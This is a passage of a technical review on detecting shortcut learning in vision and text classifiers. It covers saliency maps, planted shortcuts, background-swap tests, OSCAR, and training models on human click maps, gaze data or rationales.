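Most predictions that have low overlap with the human annotations probably don't involve a shortcut. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 5% of its predictions, and 90% of those have low overlap. Of the other predictions, 20% also have low overlap, because of incomplete annotations, legitimate context or inaccurate saliency maps. Out of 1,000 predictions, that makes 45 low-overlap cases with the shortcut and 190 without it, so 45 of the 235 low-overlap predictions, or about 19%, use the shortcut.

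These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often harmless cases have low overlap. If only 5% of them did, the share of low-overlap cases that involve the shortcut would rise from 19% to 49%. If all shortcut cases had low overlap, rather than 90% of them, the share would rise only to 21%. The result also depends on how common the shortcut is. If the model used it in 1% of predictions, the share would be about 4%.

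Low overlap is still a good way to choose cases to test. With the original figures, testing 11 low-overlap cases gives a 90% chance of including at least one shortcut. An analyst would have to test 45 randomly chosen cases for the same chance.

### Removing a feature and adding it elsewhere

To find out whether the snowmobile network uses helmets as a shortcut, an analyst could proceed as follows:

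1. State the suspicion precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "The network predicts 'snowmobile' because of the helmet" is better than "the network uses context".
2. Remove the helmet from photographs of snowmobiles and record how often the prediction changes. For comparison, make an equally large change elsewhere in the same photographs.
3. Add a helmet to photographs without snowmobiles and record how often the prediction becomes "snowmobile".
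4. Collect new photographs in which helmets and snowmobiles don't go together, such as parked snowmobiles and cyclists with helmets. Measure accuracy separately for each combination.

Removing the helmet and adding one can give different results. If the network can use either the helmet or the snowmobile itself, removing the helmet may change nothing, even though the network would mistake a cyclist with a helmet for a snowmobile. Adding a helmet may also leave the label unchanged when the bicycle is clearly visible, even if it would change the label of a blurry photograph. Recording the model's probabilities as well as its labels is therefore useful.

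Edited photographs may also cause the network to make errors because they look unnatural. New photographs avoid this problem but differ in other ways. For example, a snowmobile photographed away from snow may be parked in a garage. The evidence is strongest when both kinds of test give the same result.

As the stars and moons example showed, an ordinary test set can't replace the last step. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that when a spurious correlation changes, performance can drop especially sharply for small subgroups. For example, if 95% of snowmobile photographs include a helmet, a network that gets 98% of those right and only 30% of the others will still have an overall accuracy of about 95%.

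Researchers can test both kinds of edit on shortcuts they planted themselves. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a small patch as a shortcut for "dog" and varies how common it is in the training images. The patch is then added to pictures of ships. If the network has learned the shortcut, it should increasingly classify the ships as dogs.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested whether classifiers relied on a shortcut by removing it from test images. They put a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in each training image, in a position that depended on the label. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much lower on test images without it. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, which build up their features from small local patterns. It was also larger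 with a higher learning rate, which makes bigger adjustments at each training step.

In this experiment, the patch predicted the label perfectly, so the networks could learn to classify the training images from the patch alone. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions, and the networks may rank differently on those shortcuts. The test also doesn't show whether the patch would override a clearly visible object. The researchers could have tested this by putting the patch for one label on an image with a different label.

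### Swapping backgrounds and sentences

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They combined objects with new backgrounds in two ways. In the Mixed-Same test set, each background fits the object's label. In Mixed-Rand, the backgrounds are random and so provide no information about the label. The measure of reliance on backgrounds is

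background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

If a network gets 85% of the Mixed-Same images right and 75% of the Mixed-Rand images, the gap is 10 percentage points. Both test sets contain traces of the editing, so the traces should not affect the gap much. Xiao and colleagues found that networks can classify images accurately from backgrounds alone, and that a background from the wrong category can cause mistakes.

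This test fits the definition of a shortcut well. The object is still visible in every Mixed-Rand image, so a network that recognised objects by their own features would still classify them correctly. The test needs no saliency method and no comparison with people's marks. But the gap is an average, so a gap of 10 points could mean that every category loses a little accuracy, or that one category in ten fails completely while the others are unaffected.

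A similar test could show whether the beer model uses opinions about taste to predict aroma. An analyst would keep the sentences about aroma in each review and replace the others with sentences from another beer's review. The other review would have the same aroma score in one version of the test and be picked at random in the second. If the model relies only on the sentences about aroma, its error should be about the same in both versions. A larger error with the randomly picked reviews would suggest that it also uses the rest of the review, as "zilch" seemed to show. The analyst would first have to check the replacement sentences, because annotators may have missed some that mention the smell.

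*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to test which saliency methods reveal shortcuts based on particular words. It compares many configurations of four common methods, and some that others had dismissed as worse were better at uncovering these shortcuts. According to a later summary of the results, a method's success depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method that works on film reviews will also work on beer reviews, and would do better to plant a shortcut in the beer reviews and check whether the method finds it. *UNMASK* (2026) attempts both to discover shortcuts in text classifiers and to verify them causally.

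### Boats on water and horses with a tag

Bach and colleagues found two likely shortcuts by comparing classifiers that were about equally accurate. For boats, the older Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water. For horses, the two classifiers were even closer in accuracy, with an average precision of 80.5% for the older one and 81.6% for the deep network. The deep network's saliency map covered the horse, while the older classifier's map put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner of the photograph, which contained a copyright tag.

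The photographs came from Flickr, and many of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge nor its participants noticed this for many years.

Besides examining a single saliency map, Bach and colleagues averaged the maps over a sample of horse photographs, and the bottom-left corner still stood out. When they removed the tag from one photograph, the older classifier's map changed completely, while the deep network's map hardly changed. They conclude that the older classifier would do considerably worse without the tag, but they report only how the map changed, not whether the prediction did. They also expect it to do much worse on boats out of the water, but they report no test on such photographs. Both expectations are plausible, but confirming the one about horses would require removing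 the tag from many horse photographs, adding it to pictures of other animals, and counting the changed predictions.

Bach and colleagues' outside-inside relevance ratio shows where else the older classifier relied on context. The ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, and also for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which all tend to appear indoors. On chairs and sofas, the older classifier was about as accurate as the deep network. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues suggest this is because all three appear in cities, so a street doesn't help tell them apart.

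Whether context is a shortcut can depend on the images being classified. The older classifier used tableware to recognise dining tables, which would work well in photographs of restaurants but badly in a furniture catalogue.

Bach and colleagues do not single out horses as a category with a high ratio, possibly because only some of the horse photographs have a tag. If a shortcut affects a minority of the images in a category, the category's average may look normal.

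### Planted shortcuts in radiographs and dog photographs

In the horse photographs, a saliency map drew attention to a shortcut that nobody had expected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well maps do this when the researchers know the right answer. (Adebayo also led the earlier work on randomising a network's weights.)

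They trained networks to classify hand radiographs by bone age, detect arthritis in knee radiographs and identify dog breeds in photographs. In the training data, they tied one label to one of three signals: a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to the hand radiographs of all children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. Let f(x) be the label that a network gives to an image x without the signal, and let x + c be the same image with signal c added. If j is the label that went with the signal in training,

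spurious score = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

The score expresses the third step of the procedure above as a probability. If adding the tag to 200 radiographs that the network had put in other age groups makes it classify 180 of them as "before puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every label.

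They compared the saliency maps of these networks in three ways:

- **Detection** compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the signal. A high value means that an analyst who doesn't know about the signal is unlikely to notice a problem.
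- **False alarm** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images with the signal. A high value means that the normal network also seems to rely on it. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

All three use the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag, and its middle columns give the range for plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image.

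| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided Backpropagation, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation did this best, but it also gave the most false alarms, which fits the earlier finding that its maps barely depend on the network. The results for stripes were similar. All the methods did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

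The false alarms on the dog photographs are the most worrying result. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 to 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.77 when it didn't. A map that highlighted the tag was therefore hardly any evidence that the network used it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations depend on how prominent a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

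A comparison with people's annotations would have the same problem. If the tag lies outside the box around the dog, both kinds of network will seem to rely on context. Adding the tag to other photographs separates the two kinds clearly, but this is partly because Adebayo and colleagues used that test to define them.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps don't reveal a shortcut when the analyst only has images without the signal. The cause-for-concern values are weak support for this. They were between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, so the maps of the two networks looked quite different. But two normal networks might also have different maps, and an analyst usually has no second network for comparison.

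#### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal.

Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to concepts the user has chosen, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

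| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who weren't warned didn't clearly reject the spurious model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the ones who used TCAV did. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, so the maps may have made them slightly more cautious. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because participants who had a warning and no explanations rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one.

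TCAV was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. However, it can detect only concepts that someone thinks to test for, and it missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help confirm a shortcut if it is visible and the analyst already suspects it. The analyst should calculate the maps for images that contain the suspected feature and for the label it is thought to support. For example, if a model is suspected of using a tag on radiographs to predict "before puberty", a map for that label on a tagged radiograph may show the shortcut, but a map for another age group or of an untagged radiograph may not.

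### Information in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't find it. They also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, they made ideal maps, which highlight a planted stripe only if the network relies on it, and maps of pure noise. The detection measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, so a high value was very little evidence that the maps were informative.

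(Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between two random images. The meaning of a given value therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kind of maps, which is a reason to be careful with the scale in their paper.)

Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, replaces the human observer with a second classifier. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without one, then trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind. They tested it on the remaining 60 networks, where it had to predict from a single explanation whether a network relied on the shortcut. The score is the second classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is chance. In the toy task, the ideal maps scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

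The main experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three shortcuts: a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. With integrated gradients, accuracy was 72% to 83% on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second collection, it was at least 98% even for images that didn't contain the shortcut and whose label had nothing to do with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps for those images.

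This shows that saliency maps can contain information about a shortcut that a person would miss, but it does little to help someone audit a single network. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks, labeled by whether the network used this particular shortcut, so in that sense the shortcut was already known. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of the shortcut, such as networks learning less about shapes, instead of the shortcut itself. The two papers are compatible, because maps can contain information that the people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment could make little use of.

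### Comparing a model with one that predicts the suspected attribute

A method called OSCAR tries to use such information without asking people to interpret the maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, designed it for shortcuts linked to an attribute such as a person's sex, which a network may detect from features that people can't see. It compares three networks:

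- the network under test (T)
- a baseline (B) for the same task, with training data in which the attribute and the label are roughly independent
- a network that predicts the attribute itself (A).

The method divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by their average saliency, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. This produces one ranking per network. If the tested network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network, beyond what the baseline explains. The partial correlation measures this:

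ρ(T,A given B) = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Here r_TA is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of T and A, and r_TB and r_AB are defined in the same way. Suppose r_TA is 0.6, which is high enough to raise suspicion of a shortcut. If r_TB is 0.8 and r_AB is 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0. The tested network and the attribute network then resemble each other only because both resemble the baseline. All three may rely on the middle of the face.

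Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They selected 10,000 training images so that all but 25 of the women were blond and all but 25 of the men were not. The partial correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and about 0.85 for another. The regions that contributed most included the lower part of the face, which is useful for recognising gender but not hair colour. When the researchers linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92.

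The correlation fell as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. It became negative in the celebrity photographs and moved towards zero in the X-rays, where the regions that contributed to it were more spread out. Achara and colleagues suggest that the network may have detected breast tissue, which affects a large part of the image, though they note that this is a human interpretation.

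The experiments also show that a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. A simple classifier could identify gender almost perfectly from the internal features of both the biased network and the balanced one. Yet the biased network was much less accurate on its worst group, the combination of hair colour and gender on which it made the most mistakes.

The ranking comparison is correlational, but Achara and colleagues also used it for an intervention. They gave less weight to features from the suspected regions and more to features from regions that seemed relevant to the task. For one network on the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. When they shifted the same weights to other positions, accuracy stayed at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the location mattered. On the X-rays, the same approach raised worst-group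 accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for the other.

OSCAR doesn't require anyone to mark relevant features, but someone has to name the attribute in advance and provide labels for it. The images also have to be aligned so that each region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in every image. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions often have similar saliency, so the test probably overstates how certain the results are.

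Rankings for a whole dataset can also hide rare shortcuts, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises the same concern about shortcuts that change position or appear only in some images.

### Shortcuts that leave the overlap high

The calculation at the start assumed that 90% of shortcut cases have low overlap, but the true figure may be close to zero for some kinds of shortcut.

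A shortcut can lie inside the annotated features, like the wool texture that the older Fisher vector classifier used to recognise sheep. Such a classifier might mistake a woollen blanket for a sheep, or fail to recognise a sheep after shearing. General praise like "beautiful" in a sentence about a beer's appearance is a similar shortcut. An analyst can test for these shortcuts by changing the texture while keeping the shape, or by replacing the praise with a neutral description.

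Other shortcuts affect the whole input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can change the contrast or noise of the entire image, so there may be no single region to highlight. If the saliency map spreads evenly over the image, the overlap will be near chance, which doesn't reveal the cause. If the map happens to concentrate on the hip, the overlap will be high despite the shortcut. Comparing accuracy across scanners is a better test, as is adding one scanner's typical noise to images from another.

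A shortcut can also depend on how features relate to one another. The network that told stars from moons by their position could have a saliency map that covers each shape perfectly. In text, a model might decide that one sentence follows from another whenever they share most of their words, and so wrongly accept that "the doctor thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the doctor". People would mark the same words as evidence, because their order decides the answer. Moving the shape or reordering the words would reveal these shortcuts.

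Finally, a model can rely on the absence of a feature. The skin lesion classifier, for instance, may have treated the absence of artefacts as a sign of melanoma. A saliency map can't show this because there are no pixels to highlight.

Analysts should therefore run some of these tests on a random sample of predictions, including those with high overlap. For medical images, they can start by comparing accuracy across hospitals and scanners, because records often include both and the comparison requires no saliency maps.

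## Comparing and training models with agreement scores

Researchers use agreement scores to rank models, and some train models to score higher. In both cases, they assume that a higher score means a better model. "Better" could mean more accurate on familiar inputs, more reliable on unfamiliar ones, or easier for people to understand, and a model can improve in one of these ways but not the others.

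### Accuracy and agreement across 84 networks

Fel and colleagues compared 84 ImageNet networks, from older convolutional ones to vision transformers, with maps from ClickMe players. They expressed each network's agreement score as a fraction of the human ceiling of 0.66.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest agreement, at 38% of the ceiling. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly, but its agreement was only 22% of the ceiling. BagNet33 had the same agreement with an accuracy of 63.0%. Among the networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off.

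All of these scores are low. The scores of 38% and 22% correspond to raw correlations of about 0.25 and 0.15, and half of the networks did no better than the average click map, which doesn't depend on what is in the picture.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations for the trade-off. The newest networks may have become better than people at classifying ImageNet photographs, or they may get some of their accuracy from shortcuts in ImageNet. If the second explanation is right, agreement would be more useful than the trade-off suggests. Suppose one network recognises snowmobiles only by the vehicle and gets 90% of ordinary photographs right, while another also uses helmets and gets 93%. The second network is more accurate and agrees less with people, but it may do much worse on photographs of parked snowmobiles. Researchers have to test the networks on unusual photographs to find out whether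 agreement predicts this kind of reliability, and the paper's main text reports no such test.

The main caveat is that the networks' maps were plain gradients, which are noisy. Fel and colleagues chose them because they work on all 84 networks without being tuned for each one. By a standard formula from test theory, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the map's reliability. Two networks with the same true correlation of 0.30 with people would score about 0.25 and 0.15 if noise made up 31% of the variation in the first network's maps and 77% in the second's. The trade-off could therefore partly reflect noisier gradients in newer networks.

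Noise in the gradients can't explain all of the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, because the masked-image experiment also found a trade-off with accuracy without using saliency maps of the networks. That experiment measured how quickly people and networks became accurate as more of the picture appeared. But the 84 networks differ in design, training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show that greater accuracy causes lower agreement.

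### Newer models and other kinds of agreement

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* avoids some of these differences by training eleven versions of the same network. The versions differ in a weight α, which balances predicting the label against modelling what images look like and runs from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only).

Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at α = 0.3, but the overlap between the networks' mistakes and people's mistakes on altered photographs peaked at around 0.5 to 0.6. A separate set of networks, trained on smaller images, came closest to people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures at 0.8. Choosing a version by its click-map score would therefore give a different network than choosing by its errors. The exact peaks are uncertain, since the researchers trained only two or three copies of each version and the networks' maps again came from gradients.

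Agreement about where the evidence lies may also be a poor guide to whether people can understand what a model detects there. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six vision transformers. Two learned from ImageNet labels. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on large general datasets and then adapt to many tasks.

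The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal signals into features that ideally each stand for one thing. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described the feature in words. The analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

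On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger label-trained network scored 86 and the four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored 71 to 80. These scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with how well each model's salient regions matched people's, and correlations of 0.21 and 0.30 with two measures based on the descriptions. None of these correlations was significant, but with six models only a correlation above about 0.8 would be, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

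Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between click-map scores and agreement about how similar categories are, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. They tested many properties on the same six models, so this result needs confirmation. It fits their view that a model can use the same regions as people and still detect features there that people can't make sense of. The paper doesn't list each model's click-map score, so it can't show whether the decline that Fel and colleagues found has continued in the foundation models.

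### Training on click maps

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the players' maps, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. Training minimises this loss:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_CCE + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- g is the network's saliency map, which consists of the gradients of its output with respect to the pixels, and φ is the players' map.
- Pᵢ produces copies of a map at different scales. P₁ is the original, and each later copy is smaller and blurrier.
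- z rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter.
- The plus sign sets negative values to 0, which leaves only the pixels with above-average importance.
- The double bars measure the distance between the two maps: the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- L_CCE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
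- The last term penalises large network weights θⱼ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the first and last terms.

Suppose a picture has four patches in a row and players marked only the first, so φ is (4, 0, 0, 0). Rescaling and removing negative values gives (1.73, 0, 0, 0). If the gradients are (40, 0, 0, 0), they become the same map and the distance is 0. If they are (0, 4, 0, 0), the distance is 2.45. At a coarser scale that averages neighbouring pairs, these gradients and φ both become (2, 0), so the distance there is 0. If the gradients are (0, 0, 0, 4), the coarser scale adds a distance of 1.41 after rescaling. The loss therefore penalises a network less for relying on a patch near the marked one than for relying on a distant one.

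The researchers used all of ImageNet's training photographs and left out the map term for those without a click map. A vision transformer improved the most, with its agreement rising from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling and its accuracy improving by 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, also improved on both measures. A third, EfficientNetB0, agreed much more with people but was only slightly more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and agreement is therefore not inevitable.

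It is less clear how much of the extra accuracy came from the human maps. Fel and colleagues checked that their training settings, without the harmonizer, reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50. They mention no such check for the vision transformer, so some of its gain may come from the training settings.

#### When accuracy and agreement move apart

An earlier experiment by Linsley and colleagues has more informative controls. They added an attention module to ResNet-50. The module calculates a mask that strengthens or weakens the network's internal signals at each position in the image. An extra loss term penalised the distance between the mask and the players' map.

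The researchers tried different weights for this term. Without it, the mask explained 62.96% of the variability in the human maps. With the best weight, it explained 87.62%, and the network was also more accurate. ("Explained variability" here means the network's correlation with players divided by the correlation between two players, which was 0.58. The raw correlations were therefore about 0.37 and 0.51.)

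The table shows results on separate test images. Accuracy is low because these networks learned from only about 329,000 photographs. The boxes are rectangles around the painted areas, not ImageNet's object boxes.

| Network | Human maps in training | Accuracy | Agreement, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 36.3% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Click maps | 38.7% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 with attention module | None | 46.1% | 64.2% |
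| ResNet-50 with attention module | Boxes | 41.9% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 with attention module | Click maps | 50.7% | 88.6% |

Training on boxes increased agreement by 12 percentage points but reduced accuracy by 4. Training on click maps without the attention module raised accuracy slightly and lowered agreement. That network's agreement score of 31.2% is about what one player's map would score against another player's map of a different picture. Agreement scores were therefore a poor guide to accuracy, even among closely related networks.

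The last row is still encouraging, because detailed click maps improved accuracy where boxes did not. But the gain was much smaller when the researchers trained on all of ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.8%. This may be because human maps help most when labelled photographs are scarce, or because only about 16% of the photographs in the larger set had click maps.

### Training on gaze, with a shuffled control

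Training on human maps can increase agreement even if the network learns nothing about which regions matter in a particular picture. For instance, people tend to look near the centre, so a network could improve its score by learning that habit. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tested for this by training one vision transformer on the correct maps and another on maps shuffled between pictures. The shuffled maps reflect the same general habits but contain no information about the pictures they are paired with. Apart from chance variation in training, any difference between the two networks must therefore come from the match between maps and pictures.

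The maps came from SALICON, which estimates gaze from mouse movements. The loss had two parts:

L = L_distill + L_KL

L_KL measures how much the network's attention map, which combines the attention weights of all layers, differs from the human map. L_distill is the mean squared difference between the new and original networks' final summaries of the image. This summary is the classifier's only input. Knights kept the classifier fixed and changed only the attention weights, about a third of the network.

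The network with the correct maps matched people better than the original network and the shuffled control did on all five measures. Knights then compared how much attention each network gave to different kinds of objects. In the table, a positive value means the network gave more attention per pixel to people and animals than to inanimate objects, or more to small objects than to large ones.

| Preference | People | Original network | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
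|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals over inanimate objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small over large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |

Shuffled maps produced about half of the change in the first preference and 40% of the change in the second. Without this control, readers could easily have credited the whole change to what people had looked at in each picture. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Linsley and colleagues describe a shuffled control in their main text. For click maps, the comparison with boxes partly makes up for this, but the boxes were still paired with the right pictures.

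Accuracy hardly changed. Knights reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the results were 222 times more likely if accuracy was equal than if it differed. The factor was 243 on photographs with distortions such as fog, and 89 on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary the background, viewpoint and rotation of objects. Knights presents this as alignment "at no cost", but the network was no better on unusual photographs either, so greater agreement did not improve generalisation in this experiment.

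When Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and the correlation with people fell from 0.39 to 0.11, even though the loss rewarded agreement. Knights suggests that convolutional networks are harder to align because they have no separate attention weights. That may be part of the reason, but the harmonizer made ResNet-50 more accurate and more similar to people. The problem may therefore lie in Knights's training procedure, which used a different kind of saliency map and changed only the last block of layers.

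### Training on rationales

Researchers can train text classifiers in a similar way, by rewarding them for giving more attention to the words that people marked. Kamp and colleagues tested this on four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Their loss was

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

The first term compares the correct label y with the model's prediction ŷ. The second compares the model's attention weights â with the human marks a, which are 1 for marked words and 0 for all others. The models were given the marks only during training, so they classified the test texts without them.

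The six datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, arguments, whether one sentence follows from another, and two grammatical tasks. For the grammatical tasks, the models had to detect whether a sentence contained a certain kind of phrase or name, and the words in that phrase or name served as the rationale. The researchers trained each model three times per task with different random seeds. They measured the benefit as

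AR = F1 with rationales / F1 without rationales

F1 here measures how well the model predicts labels, not the overlap between two sets of words. If rationales raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.77, AR would be 1.10.

Rationales helped in some combinations of task and model, but not consistently. The clearest benefit was for BERT in a cross-domain test of recognising arguments. In this test, the models trained on 4,000 texts about some topics, such as the minimum wage, and classified 2,000 texts about other topics. Kamp and colleagues note that such models tend to learn the vocabulary of a topic instead of the general structure of an argument. The rationales may have made BERT rely less on this vocabulary, though the gain alone doesn't show which words it stopped using.

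Kamp and colleagues found that good sufficiency scores, which indicate that the marked words alone are enough for a model's prediction, did not predict larger performance gains from directing the model's attention to those words. The scores also did not predict how easily a model could learn to identify the marked words. An analyst therefore can't use sufficiency to decide which rationales are worth adding to training.

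Earlier results were also mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite Carton and colleagues (2022), who found that rationales improved accuracy by 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, and Ferreira and colleagues (2025), who found that rationales don't necessarily help on texts from another domain. Kozlova and colleagues (2024) trained models on eye-tracking data to work out what words like "it" refer to, and mostly found no improvement.

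### Changing the map without changing the decision

Training that rewards agreement can change a saliency map while leaving the decision rule the same. Suppose a network detects dogs from a tag in the corner of the photograph. Let a be the visibility of the dog's face and b the visibility of the tag, each from 0 to 1. The network outputs F(a, b) = b and predicts "dog" when the output is above 0.5. The gradient is 0 for the face and 1 for the tag, so the map correctly highlights the tag.

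After training on click maps, the output might be

F(a, b) = min(1, 2b) + 0.01a

When the tag is fully visible, changing it slightly has no effect on the output, so its gradient is 0. The gradient for the face is 0.01. The harmonizer rescales the map, so the small size of the face's gradient makes no difference, and the map now highlights only the face and matches the players perfectly. But removing the tag lowers the output by 1, while hiding the face lowers it by only 0.01. The network still gives the same label as before to every photograph in which the tag is either fully visible or absent.

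This example is artificial, but *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* gives some reason to take the risk seriously, because its fine-tuning method deliberately shifts a model's explanations. Knights' loss rewards something similar. If L_distill reached 0 on every possible image, the new network would make the same predictions as the original, even if its attention map changed. In practice the two networks will differ somewhat, but the loss penalises changes in the information that the classifier receives.

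The reversed preference for small objects isn't convincing evidence of a different decision rule. Knights argues that it shows a real change in the network because the loss did not include object size. But the human maps already contain a preference for small objects, so a network that learns to reproduce them should acquire some of it. Knights also measured the preference in the attention map, which the loss had trained.

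The attention module that Linsley and colleagues used is more closely connected to the decision, because its mask directly changes the network's internal signals. But ResNet-50 also has connections that carry signals past the mask, so the mask could highlight a dog's face while information about the lawn still reaches the classifier.

#### Testing the decision rule

An intervention test can distinguish a change in how a network makes decisions from a change only in its map. The analyst changes the same features in the same inputs for the original network, the trained network and a control network trained on shuffled maps, then compares how often their predictions change. Suppose replacing the background changes 20% of the original network's predictions. If it changes 8% of the trained network's predictions and 19% of the control's, training on the correct maps has probably reduced the network's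 reliance on backgrounds. If all three figures are about 20%, a better match between the trained network's map and the human map is no evidence that the network decides differently.

The network also has to remain accurate when the object is visible, because a network that always predicted the same label would never change its answer even though it wasn't relying on the object.

Fel and colleagues came closest to such a test. In their masked-image experiment, the harmonized vision transformer used the visible features more like people did, even though it hadn't been trained on that task. This is good evidence that its behaviour changed along with its map. But the experiment hid the background from every network, so it couldn't show whether the harmonized transformer would rely less on the background when both object and background were visible.

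Linsley and colleagues mostly compared maps with other maps. On COCO photographs, the maps' overlap with object outlines was 0.26 for the network trained on click maps and 0.03 for the network trained without them. The gradients of the network trained on click maps also looked more concentrated on parts that people use. These gradients are somewhat independent evidence because the loss trained the mask and not the gradients. Neither check tests how changing the background affects the network's label.

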